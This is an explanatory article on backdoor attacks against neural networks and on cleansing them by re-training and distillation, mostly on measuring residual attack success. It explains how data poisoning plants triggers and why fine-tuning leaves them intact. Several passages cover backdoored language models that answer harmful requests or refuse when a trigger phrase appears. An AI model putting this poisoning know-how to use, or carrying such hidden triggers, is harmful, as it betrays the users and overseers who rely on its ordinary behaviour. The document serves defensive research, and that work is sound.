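# Do backdoors survive distillation and re-training? Cleansing defences and the measurement of residual attack success

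## Backdoors and the attempt to remove them

A backdoor in a neural network is a learned link between a trigger, which is a pattern in the input, and an output chosen by an attacker. Without the trigger, the network behaves as its owner expects. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate defences, dates the first such attacks to 2017 and counts 183 papers on defences at leading conferences since 2018. Many of those defences try to cleanse a backdoored model, that is, to change it so that the trigger stops working. Two common methods are re-training the model on clean data and distilling it, which means training a second model to imitate it. Either method may weaken the link without removing it.

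*Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that sorts photographs of traffic signs. The trigger is a small patch, and the target, the class that the attacker wants, is "priority sign", which gives a driver right of way. The classifier labels an ordinary stop sign correctly, but it labels a stop sign or any other sign "priority sign" when the patch is on it.

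In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector for US traffic signs to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs when a sticker about the size of a Post-it note was present. With a yellow square as the trigger, the attack worked on 90.3% of stop signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested the network on ordinary photographs would have had no reason to suspect it. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

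### How the link gets into the model

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. The attacker copies some photographs of other signs, such as stop signs and speed-limit signs, pastes the patch onto each copy, changes its label to "priority sign" and mixes the copies into the training set. If $M$ of the $N$ training examples are poisoned, the poisoning rate is $M/N$. Gu and colleagues found that 10% was enough in their experiments on handwritten digits, and Han and colleagues cite an attack that needed only 0.01%. An attacker who runs the training can do more, and can even set the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) by hand.

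Attacks that change labels are strong because a patched stop sign labelled "priority sign" looks almost the same as a clean stop sign labelled "stop", so the model can fit both only by relying heavily on the patch. *Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors* (2022) points out that this strength also makes the attack easier to detect. Some neurons respond abnormally strongly to the trigger, and the model's predictions on triggered inputs hardly vary when a defender adds noise. A person looking through the data may also notice a stop sign with the wrong label.

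The alternative is to leave every label correct, in what researchers call a clean-label or label-consistent attack. Here the attacker patches only photographs of real priority signs. Done naively, this fails. As *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) explains, the model can already recognise those images by their ordinary features, so it has little need of the patch. The remedy is to make the poisoned images harder to classify before adding the patch. One recipe, which *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* (2022) sets out, uses a second network with weights $\theta_2$ that belongs to the attacker:

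$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \delta} \mathcal{L}(x', y, \theta_2)$$

From all images $x'$ within a small distance $\delta$ of the original $x$, the attacker picks the one on which the second network does worst at predicting the correct label $y$. The result still looks like a priority sign to a person, but its ordinary features are less useful for training, so the model learns to rely on the patch. The patch then works on signs of any class.

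### What the defender has to work with

In most of this literature, the defender has downloaded or bought a finished model from someone untrustworthy. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) and *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) also give the defender a small clean set equal to 5% of the training data. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, that is 2,500 images. This assumption is generous to the defender, since someone has to vouch for every image. In the setting of Han and colleagues, however, the defender does not know the trigger, the poisoning rate or the target.

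A real defender can measure clean accuracy but cannot directly measure whether the backdoor still works. Researchers can measure the attack success rate (ASR), roughly the share of triggered inputs that produce the target output, because they planted the backdoor themselves.

The usual reason for repairing a backdoored model instead of training a new one is that repair takes less time and computation. One way to repair a model is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train from the existing weights, usually with smaller steps. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) could fine-tune AlexNet, an image network of moderate size, within an hour, whereas training it from scratch can take more than six days. A defender with a twentieth of the data would also get a much worse model by training from scratch.

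Some defences act earlier, during training. They suit a defender who holds the whole dataset, including the poison, and controls the training run. The defender can look for examples on which the model's error falls at an unusual rate, or that cluster together in the model's internal features, and keep them from influencing the trained model. Abad and colleagues count about a third of published defences as working during training and nearly 60% as working on a finished model. Cleansing a downloaded model falls in the second group. It also differs from detection because, as Li and colleagues note, a correctly flagged model still has its backdoor.

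The downloaded model may be a self-supervised encoder rather than a complete classifier. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, without assigning the image to a class. Self-supervised training needs no labels because it creates its task from the data. In contrastive learning, for example, the encoder learns to give similar features to two altered copies of one photograph and different features to copies of different photographs. This takes a great deal of data and computing, so developers download an encoder from a platform such as Hugging Face and train a small classifier on its features, using their own labelled examples. An attacker can plant a backdoor in the encoder by making the features of a patched stop sign resemble those of a priority sign. The developer's classifier then mistakes the patched stop sign for a priority sign.

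### Distillation and its loss

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed distillation to compress large models, with no thought of security. A large model, the teacher, processes a set of inputs, and a smaller one, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's full output instead of only the correct label. That output is a probability for each class. The network computes it from raw scores $z_i$, called logits, with the softmax function:

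$$q_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the teacher's logits for a clean stop sign are 8 for "stop", 4 for "priority sign" and 0 for "warning". At $T=1$ the probabilities are about 98%, 2% and 0.03%, and the student learns little beyond the correct answer. At $T=4$ they are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the teacher's ranking of the wrong answers noticeably affects the student's training.

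Write $p(T)$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q(T)$ for the student's and $y$ for the correct label. The general distillation loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is then

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,q(1)\big) + \lambda\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(T)\,\|\,q(T)\big)$$

The cross-entropy term, CE, penalises the student for giving the correct label a low probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the teacher's and student's probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with much less weight on the correct labels. They wrote the second term as a cross-entropy too, which differs from the KL version only by the entropy of the teacher's output, and the student cannot affect that. The factor $T^2$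 compensates for the gradients of the second term shrinking as $1/T^2$. Without it, raising the temperature would weaken the teacher's influence on the student.

On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors and a small one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's outputs at a temperature of 20. In another run, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one bias term, which training without 3s had left far too low, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. So a student can acquire behaviour that its own training images never display, which is useful for compression but a concern if the teacher has a backdoor.

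Defenders who use distillation for cleansing train the student in the same way, but want it to learn the teacher's ordinary skill without the backdoor. The teacher may be the suspect model itself or a partly repaired copy. The student can also be trained to match something other than the teacher's outputs. Li and colleagues, for instance, match maps of where the two networks are active internally.

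### Two meanings of "defensive distillation"

The phrase "defensive distillation" originally referred to a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly, after training, so that an untampered model gets them wrong. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network at a high temperature and used its probabilities as labels for the same images. They then trained a second network of identical design on those labels and set the temperature back to 1 for use. The success rate of the attack they tested fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They explicitly did not consider attacks at training time.

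Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke this defence in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They showed that distillation had only made the inputs to the softmax very large. At temperature 1 the output then saturates and the gradients that an attacker follows nearly vanish, but the adversarial examples remain. They scaled those inputs back down, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and got the misclassification they wanted on 96.4% of digit images. The attacks in their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), succeeded against distilled networks on every image tested.

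In work on backdoors, defensive distillation means distillation used to remove a backdoor. The defeat of Papernot and colleagues' older method does not show that this one fails, because they started with a clean teacher and wanted a smoother student, whereas a defender facing a backdoor may have a teacher that an attacker has tampered with.

### Why clean data need not erase a backdoor

Training changes each weight in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. On a clean set, the loss depends only on the model's outputs for clean images. Our traffic-sign model can classify every clean sign correctly and still label patched signs "priority sign", so removing the link between the patch and that label would not lower the loss.

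In the simplest case, clean data provides no gradient at all for changing a backdoor neuron. Many networks use neurons that compute $a = \max(0,\, w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the output of the previous layer. If $w \cdot h + b$ is negative for every clean image, the neuron always outputs zero on clean data and the gradient for its weights $w$ is zero. Fine-tuning on clean data then changes those weights only through weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little. Gu and colleagues had found neurons of roughly this kind in their traffic-sign network, which became active only when the trigger was present. A user who kept that network's feature-extracting layers and trained new final layers on clean Swedish signs got 74.9% accuracy on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network derived from an original without the backdoor got 72.7% and 70.2%.

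Liu and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning often works poorly because of the silent neurons. It cut the success rate of a traffic-sign attack only from 99.1% to 92.1%, though that attack counted any wrong label as a success, which makes it hard to suppress. Fine-tuning reduced the success rate of a speech-recognition backdoor from 77% to 43.5%, and that of a face-recognition backdoor from 100% to 0%. Silent neurons alone cannot explain the face-recognition result. Fine-tuning may have altered earlier layers, which clean and triggered images share, enough that the trigger no longer reached the neurons that respond to it.

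Liu and colleagues also built an attack that forces clean and triggered inputs through the same neurons, so that clean data produces gradients in the neurons the backdoor uses. Fine-tuning cut the traffic-sign attack's success rate from 89.9% to 41.9%, a far better result than before, but cut the speech attack's only to 52%. Fine-tuning on clean data can therefore change the shared neurons, but the changes won't necessarily remove the backdoor.

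Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on silent neurons. A backdoored model already fits clean images well, so fine-tuning on them produces small gradients everywhere. Zhu's team fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model for 100 epochs (passes through the clean set) to remove a backdoor planted by an attack that blends a faint second image over the whole picture. ASR fell from 97.71% to 82.22%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.44% to 92.48%. The neurons most involved in the backdoor received gradients no larger than the others did, and most weights barely changed.

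Fine-tuning starts from weights the attacker chose. Liu and colleagues observe that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning if some set of weights near that start fits the clean data and still contains it. Adding enough random noise to the weights first would destroy any backdoor, since in the limit this amounts to training from scratch, but they leave open how much noise is needed.

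## How residual attack success is measured

The residual ASR is the attack success rate that remains after a defence. Fine-tuning left an ASR of 82% in Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, so the backdoor clearly survived, but smaller residuals are harder to interpret. Researchers differ on which images to count, and a few per cent can come from ordinary classification errors unrelated to a backdoor.

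### The formula and its denominator

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the test images and $y_i$ the true label of $x_i$. Write $f$ for the model, $t$ for the target and $x_i \odot \Delta$ for an image with the trigger $\Delta$ added. The formula that Han and colleagues print divides by the whole test set:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i \odot \Delta)=t\big]$$

The function $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the traffic-sign example, the test set includes real priority signs. A model with no backdoor labels a patched priority sign "priority sign", which is correct, yet this formula counts it as a success for the attacker. The alternative leaves out every image whose true label is already the target:

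$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{excl}} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i\neq t}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i \odot \Delta)=t\big]}{\big|\{i : y_i \neq t\}\big|}$$

On a test set with ten classes of equal size, a perfect never-poisoned model that ignores the trigger scores 10% by the first formula and 0% by the second. For any model that still recognises all the triggered images of the target class, the two are related by

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{all}} = 0.1 + 0.9\,\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{excl}}$$

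A backdoor that always works scores 100% under both formulas, but a residual of 5% under the second becomes 14.5% under the first. The choice of formula therefore hardly affects the figure for an undefended model but can nearly triple it for a well-cleansed one. The difference also depends on the dataset, because a perfect model's score under the first formula equals the target class's share of the test set, which is only half a percentage point with 200 equal classes.

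*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the field's main benchmark, compares attacks and defences in 11,492 pairings and appears to leave target-class images out when calculating ASR. It defines ASR as the accuracy of poisoned samples "to the target class" and doesn't mention the denominator there. But it also states that ASR and the share of triggered images given their true label can never add up to more than 1. That is guaranteed only without target-class images, since a patched priority sign labelled "priority sign" would count towards both. Zhu and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with the benchmark and follows its default settings, explicitly say that they remove those images.

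A paper's printed formula may not match its code. In one of Han and colleagues' experiments on STL10, a set of photographs in ten equal classes, the defended model had an accuracy of 70.55% and an ASR of 1.81%. If that model recognised about 70% of the triggered images from the target class, those images alone would have added 7 points to the ASR under the formula above. Perhaps the researchers excluded them despite the formula, or perhaps the model did unusually badly on that class.

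Short definitions can also leave the denominator unclear. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) defines ASR as the fraction of triggered inputs "misclassified as the target". Images that already belong to the target class can't be misclassified as the target, so this definition excludes them from the numerator, but it doesn't specify whether they count in the denominator. If they do, even a perfect attack on ten equal-sized classes has an ASR of only 90%.

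Some attacks have no single target class, so no images need to be left out when measuring ASR. In the all-to-all version of BadNets, for example, the trigger moves every image to the next class in the list. The model usually has to classify an image correctly before it can shift the label, which limits the ASR even without a defence. Zhu and colleagues measured an ASR of 74.42% on undefended CIFAR-10 models but only 27.81% on Tiny ImageNet, where clean accuracy was just 56%.

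### What to compare a residual with

Residual ASR should be reported with the undefended model's ASR, or a reader can't tell a successful defence from an attack that never worked. It should also be compared with the ASR of a never-poisoned model given the same trigger, because a trigger can cause errors without a backdoor. A patch may cover the distinguishing part of a sign, and a second image blended over the whole picture makes everything harder to recognise. The model will assign some of these misclassified images to the target class. If a never-poisoned ten-class model misclassifies 10% of triggered images and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, its ASR is 1.1% with target-class images left out. Real errors are seldom even, so the figure could be several times higher for a target that resembles other classes. Ideally, the never-poisoned model should go through the same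 cleansing, because cleansing may cause errors too.

A backdoor in a language model often targets a type of behaviour, such as answering harmful requests, which the model may also show without the trigger. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, therefore report a false trigger rate, which is how often the target behaviour appears without the trigger. They distilled backdoored versions of Llama 2, an open language model, into clean students, gave each student 300 harmful requests and had another language model judge the replies. One student, distilled from a model with the trigger phrase "Current year: 2024", gave harmful answers to 17 of the 300 requests (5.7%) with the trigger and 11 (3.7%) without it.

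Seventeen hits are few enough for chance to matter. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that works well when they are small, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 17/300$, $n = 300$ and $z = 1.96$, the interval runs from 3.6% to 8.9%. For the 11 hits without the trigger, it runs from 2.1% to 6.4%. The two rates differ by 2 points and, if the samples are independent, the approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to +5.4 points. The data are therefore consistent both with a student that has no backdoor and with one in which the trigger adds 5 points.

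If both counts come from the same 300 requests, as seems likely, a paired comparison, which uses only the requests where the trigger changed the outcome, is more sensitive. In the case most favourable to finding a backdoor, all 11 requests that succeeded without the trigger also succeeded with it, and the trigger added six more. A split of six to nothing, in either direction, would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If instead seven requests succeeded only with the trigger and one only without it, the totals would be the same, but the probability of a split at least that uneven would be 7%. The published percentages are not enough to tell which of these happened.

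The original Llama 2 model gave harmful answers without the trigger about 1% of the time. Comparing the student's 5.7% with that 1% would overstate the backdoor's strength, because the student's behaviour without the trigger had also changed. Distillation itself may have caused some of that change. In later experiments with Llama 3 models, De Muri and colleagues also distilled students from a clean teacher. These students gave harmful answers to about 10% of requests without the trigger, and to about 20% when the distillation data consisted of mathematics problems. A student distilled from a clean teacher, tested with and without the trigger, is therefore a better control than the original model.

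In a 2026 post on backdoored language models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues added another useful control by testing words that nobody had planted as triggers. They trained backdoors into six models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, mostly to make the models answer harmful requests. They then tested a list of likely triggers plus 12,000 random tokens (words or pieces of words) from the models' vocabularies. Many tokens other than the planted trigger also had high ASRs, and in Qwen3-4B the planted trigger ranked only around the middle. A high ASR for the planted trigger in such a model is partly a sign that the training weakened its refusals in general. If a defence lowers the planted trigger's ASR to that of a random token, it has removed whatever was special about the trigger, but the model might still be unsafe.

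Hughes and colleagues also measured ASR on harmful requests from datasets they had not used to plant the backdoor, and the attack still worked. The same check matters when measuring residual ASR, because a defence might suppress the trigger only on inputs like those the defender tested.

None of these intervals covers variation between training runs. With 9,000 triggered test images, the sampling error on a residual of 5% is less than half a percentage point either way, but Wu and colleagues point out that attack performance often varies a good deal when researchers repeat an attack with a different random choice of images to poison. If each defence was run only once, a 2-point difference between two defences can be well outside the sampling error and still reflect only variation between runs.

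### Accuracy and the composite scores

A model that labels every image "stop" has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero when the attacker's target is "priority sign", but it can't recognise any other sign. Papers therefore report clean accuracy alongside ASR. Wu and colleagues add robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. If a model labels a stop sign with the trigger on it as a speed-limit sign, the car still doesn't stop, and this error lowers robust accuracy but doesn't count towards ASR.

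When target-class images are left out, the triggered images that count towards neither ASR nor robust accuracy are those classified as some third class, neither the correct one nor the target. Wu and colleagues found that the share of these images was smallest on CIFAR-10 and increased across a set of German traffic signs, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, in that order. They attribute the order to the number of classes, which is 10, 43, 100 and 200 respectively. The number of classes can explain only part of the increase, because their ordinary Tiny ImageNet model misclassified 42% of clean images, so many triggered images would have gone to a wrong class without any backdoor. The traffic signs are better evidence for their explanation, because the share was larger there than on CIFAR-10 even though clean accuracy was higher, at 98.11%. For a cleansed model, it is sensible to compare robust accuracy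 with clean accuracy on the same images.

Several teams combine the measures into one number, which makes it easier to rank defences. Zhu and colleagues introduced the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta\mathrm{ASR}) - \max(0,\Delta\mathrm{ACC}) + 1}{2}$$

Here $\Delta\mathrm{ASR}$ and $\Delta\mathrm{ACC}$ are the drops in ASR and clean accuracy from the undefended model to the defended one. A defence that lowers ASR from 1 to 0 with no loss of accuracy scores 1. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and a defence scores below that only if it lowers accuracy more than ASR. Wu and colleagues also use the rating, along with their own variant, which replaces the drop in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy.

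The following results from Zhu and colleagues, all in per cent, show how the rating behaves.

| Attack, defence and dataset | Clean accuracy, before and after | ASR, before and after | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency trigger, Neural Cleanse, CIFAR-10 | 93.01, 93.01 | 99.06, 99.06 | 50.00 |
| Blended image, fine-tuning, CIFAR-10 | 93.44, 92.48 | 97.71, 82.22 | 57.26 |
| All-to-all BadNets, FT-SAM, Tiny ImageNet | 55.99, 52.24 | 27.81, 2.09 | 60.99 |
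| Sinusoidal trigger, Anti-Backdoor Learning, CIFAR-10 | 84.49, 48.06 | 97.87, 0.00 | 80.72 |

Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger and train the model to ignore it, changed nothing here and still scored 50. FT-SAM, the modified fine-tuning that Zhu and colleagues propose, left a residual ASR of only 2.09% in the third row, but it scored barely higher than the fine-tuning that left 82.22% because the all-to-all attack in that row had a low ASR to begin with. Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defence used during training, has the best score in the table even though it reduced accuracy by more than 36 points and the resulting classifier misclassified over half of all clean images. The rating gives a point of accuracy and a point of ASR equal weight, but few users of a traffic-sign classifier would consider them equally important.

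Han and colleagues use a balanced score that depends only on the defended model:

$$\mathrm{BS} = 0.5\cdot\mathrm{ACC} + 0.5\cdot\log_2(2-\mathrm{ASR})$$

The logarithm is 1 when ASR is 0 and falls to 0 when ASR is 1. In one of their distillation set-ups, average accuracy was 0.688 and average ASR was 0.153. Then

$$\mathrm{BS} = 0.5 \times 0.688 + 0.5 \times \log_2(1.847) = 0.344 + 0.443 = 0.787$$

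which agrees with the 0.79 they report. Since the score ignores the undefended model, it avoids the difficulty with weak attacks, but it has an odd feature of its own. Cutting ASR from 100% to 90% raises the score by 0.069, whereas cutting it from 10% to 0% raises it by only 0.037. Differences between good defences, most of which lie at the low end, therefore count for about half as much as equal differences between bad ones.

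The balanced score also has no natural zero point. A program that guesses at random among ten classes has an accuracy and an ASR of 10% each, which gives it a balanced score of 0.51. Han and colleagues' undefended encoders averaged 75.92% accuracy and 99.17% ASR under the same attack, for a score of 0.39. A score of 0.79 is a large improvement over 0.39, but a score of 0.5 does not mean "half repaired". Accuracy and ASR are more informative than either composite and take up hardly more space.

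### Cut-offs and averages

Some papers use a threshold for residual ASR to decide whether a defence succeeded. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, count an attack as defended if its ASR is below 15%. With such a threshold, a difference too small for any user to notice can decide the outcome. In their comparison, one defence passed with an ASR of 14.87% against one attack, while another failed with 15.17% against a different attack.

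The cut-off also does not account for the ASR before a defence is applied. One clean-label attack in the same comparison had an ASR of 0.61% before any defence, on a set of photographs in 100 classes with 0.5% of the training data poisoned. Every defence therefore counted as a success against it, including one that raised the ASR to 0.93%. The cut-off does not account for lost clean accuracy either. A defence called SAU clearly passed by reducing another attack's ASR from 99.56% to 2.93%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 83.92% to 67.38%.

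The strictness of a 15% limit on ASR also depends on whether the denominator includes images from the target class. If it does, and the model recognises all of those images, then with ten equal classes the model passes only if its ASR on the other images is below 5.6%. With 100 equal classes, the corresponding limit is 14.1%. Peng and colleagues define ASR as the share of attack samples "misclassified as the target label", which suggests that they exclude target-class images, so their 15% limit applies directly to the other images. Applying the same limit to results that include target-class images would be a stricter test.

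Whether an attack success rate (ASR) of 15% is low enough depends on how many times the attacker can try. If an attacker can try five times and each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.15, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.85^5$, or about 56%. Successive photographs of one sign are not independent, so the true chance could be well below 56%, or close to 100% if the trigger happens to work on that sign. Because ASR is an average over images, a trigger that works occasionally on every sign can have the same ASR as one that works reliably on a few.

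Averaging over attacks also loses information. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Neural Attention Distillation, the method of Li and colleagues, left an average residual attack success of 23.69% over ten attacks. Seven of the ten results were below 11%, with 0.73% the lowest, and the other three were 55.04%, 70.77% and 75.47%. An attacker who knows this will use one of those three attacks, so the worst result is usually more relevant to security than the mean.

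Averaging over tasks can also hide differences in residual attack success. Han and colleagues tested encoders by building three classifiers on each. With two different teachers for the distillation, the average residuals were 15.27% and 15.01%, and both balanced scores were 0.79. On pictures of house numbers, however, the residual was 28.53% with the first teacher and 37.61% with the second. A residual of only 1.81% on STL10 lowered the second teacher's average.

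In the same paper, Han and colleagues write that distillation reduces ASR from 80.87% to 27.51%, but the two figures seem to cover different sets of attacks. The starting figure equals the mean of two undefended averages in one of their tables, 99.73% for an attack called BadEncoder and 62.01% for one called BASSL. The final figure matches the average for BadEncoder alone, where the three classifiers had residuals of 6.44%, 24.37% and 51.71%. For BASSL, the same method left an average of 9.32%. If this reading of the tables is right, the headline result understates the improvement, since the average residual over both attacks would be about 18%. It also omits that on one task the trigger still worked more than half the time.

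### Matching a string or judging behaviour in text

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so it is easy to check whether it chose the attacker's target class. Checking a language model is harder because it can produce the same behaviour in many different wordings. If an attacker trains a model to refuse ordinary requests with one fixed sentence, a researcher can search each reply for that sentence, which takes little effort and requires no judgement. But a defence may then appear to work when the model still refuses, but in slightly different words.

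In a 2026 blog post, a researcher working alone tested how much this matters. The test built on *Backdoor Attribution*, which proposes two ways to remove a backdoor from a language model without re-training it. The researcher planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, two open models with about 7 billion parameters, by fine-tuning them on a mixture of ordinary and poisoned examples. The backdoor was meant to make the models reply "I am sorry. I can not help with that" to any prompt containing "Current Year: 2024". The attack success rate (ASR) was the share of triggered prompts whose reply contained that exact text. The 256 test prompts came from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and had not appeared in the fine-tuning data.

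Both removal methods act on attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. The researcher first replaced each head's activity on clean prompts with its activity on triggered ones, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the fixed reply. The first method sets the output of the highest-ranked heads to zero. The second sums the average activity of those heads on poisoned prompts into a "backdoor vector" and subtracts it from the model's internal state at one layer.

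To judge behaviour instead of wording, the researcher had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, classify every reply as good, strange, wrong or refused. A strange reply contained a suitable answer but also something irrelevant or a small mistake. A wrong reply was false, did not address the question or ignored part of the instruction.

Changing the measure removed nearly all of the first method's apparent success on Llama 2. Switching off 32 heads reduced the share of replies containing the exact sentence from 99.61% to 65.23%, but about 99% of replies were refusals of some kind. In 58 of the 256 replies, the model had written a variation on "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry", and the string search had counted each of those as a success for the defence.

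For the second method, the researcher defined a behavioural attack success rate (BASR):

$$\mathrm{BASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of good answers after removal}}{\text{share of good answers expected from the baseline}}$$

The baseline is needed because the model doesn't always answer well even without the trigger. Suppose a defence makes the model refuse half of all triggered prompts, in wording that the string match misses, and answer the rest normally. The string-based ASR is then 0, while the BASR is 0.5.

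On Llama 2, 30.47% of the replies to triggered prompts were good after removal, against an expected 65.63%, so the BASR was 53.6%. It had been 100% before removal, so it fell by 46%, compared with 95% by the string-based measure. On Qwen2.5, 20.70% of the replies were good after removal, against an expected 73.83%. The BASR fell from 99.47% to 72.0%, a reduction of 28%, compared with 75% by the string-based measure.

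The choice of measure also changed which layer looked best for subtracting the vector. On Llama 2, exact matching favoured layer 20, but 69.5% of the replies there were "Sorry. I can not help with that", the planted reply without its first two words. Layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers and fewer than half as many refusals. The 46% comes from the layer that did best on the behavioural measure, and it would have been far lower at layer 20.

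The researcher also ran the first method on prompts without the trigger. Switching off heads made both models worse at ordinary requests and led them to refuse some harmless ones. In Qwen2.5, the damage began with only two heads switched off. The researcher found no setting in either model that weakened the backdoor without such damage.

The string search clearly missed refusals in this experiment, but the size of the gap is less certain. One person did the study, testing one kind of backdoor in two fairly small models and using a model as the judge. The researcher labelled 280 replies by hand and agreed with the judge on 256 (91.4%). After reading the judge's reasoning on the other 24, the researcher decided that the judge was wrong on 13 and the human label was wrong on 11, which gives the judge an accuracy of 95.4%. The check would have been stronger with a second person who hadn't seen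 that reasoning. With 256 prompts, the 95% interval for the 46% reduction on Llama 2 is roughly 38% to 57%, assuming the two shares of good answers are independent.

BASR also measures more than the link between trigger and target. If subtracting the vector made the model answer a question incorrectly, BASR would count that as a success for the attacker, even though the attacker wanted a refusal. The score is close to robust accuracy in image classification, adjusted for how well the model does without the trigger. To measure how much of the backdoor remains, a researcher should report refusals separately and apply the same removal method to a never-poisoned model to see how much damage the method itself does.

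## Distillation as a way to cleanse a model

A defender who distils a backdoored classifier on clean images never shows the student the trigger. Any fall in ASR must therefore come from the choice of teacher, the student's initial weights or what the student is trained to match. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD; Li et al., 2021) uses a partly repaired teacher to train a student that still has the backdoor. Researchers still compare new defences with it.

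### How Neural Attention Distillation works

The defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored classifier on a set of clean images. This copy becomes the teacher, and its weights stay fixed. The student is the original classifier, still backdoored. It trains for a few epochs on the same clean images, learning to classify them correctly and to match the teacher's internal activity.

A layer in an image network outputs a stack of $C$ grids, called channels. Each channel records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place in the image. Write $F_i^l$ for channel $i$ at layer $l$. NAD collapses the stack into one grid, the attention map, by squaring every entry and adding up the channels:

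$$\mathcal{A}(F^l) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i^l|^2$$

These maps are unrelated to the attention heads of language models. Squaring gives extra weight to places where a few channels respond strongly. Suppose three channels have the values 4, 0 and 0 at the patch on a stop sign, and 1, 1 and 1 at the lettering. Adding the values gives 4 for the patch and 3 for the lettering, but adding their squares gives 16 and 3. When Li and colleagues plotted the maps of backdoored models for images with a trigger, the activity was concentrated on the trigger.

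At each chosen layer, NAD scales both maps to length 1 and measures the distance between them, with $T$ for the teacher and $S$ for the student:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NAD}}^l = \left\| \frac{\mathcal{A}(F_T^l)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F_T^l)\|_2} - \frac{\mathcal{A}(F_S^l)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F_S^l)\|_2} \right\|_2$$

The full loss is an average over the clean set $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(F_S(x),\,y\big) + \beta\sum_{l=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NAD}}^l\Big]$$

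The cross-entropy term keeps the student accurate, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training makes the student's maps match the teacher's. $K$, the number of layers compared, was three in the experiments. Unlike the general distillation loss, this loss has no term for the teacher's output probabilities.

Li and colleagues tested NAD on a small residual network with 5% of the training data as the clean set. In the table below, the reflection attack used German traffic signs and the others used CIFAR-10. Each cell gives ASR, then clean accuracy, in per cent.

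| Attack | Undefended | Fine-tuning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100, 85.65 | 17.18, 81.22 | 4.77, 81.17 |
| Trojan patch, computed from the network | 100, 81.24 | 71.76, 77.88 | 19.63, 79.16 |
| Blended noise | 99.97, 84.95 | 36.60, 81.22 | 4.04, 81.68 |
| Clean-label patch | 99.21, 82.43 | 75.08, 81.73 | 9.18, 80.34 |
| Sinusoidal stripes | 99.91, 84.36 | 9.18, 81.28 | 2.52, 81.95 |
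| Reflection | 95.16, 82.38 | 14.38, 80.34 | 3.18, 80.73 |
| Average | 99.04, 83.50 | 37.36, 80.61 | 7.22, 80.83 |

This was a clear advance at the time. Fine-pruning, which removes little-used neurons before fine-tuning, left an average ASR of 67.00%, and mode connectivity repair left 25.59%. Another table in the same paper gives slightly lower residual ASRs for BadNets (3.81%) and blended noise (3.04%), but the published average of 7.22% matches only the figures above.

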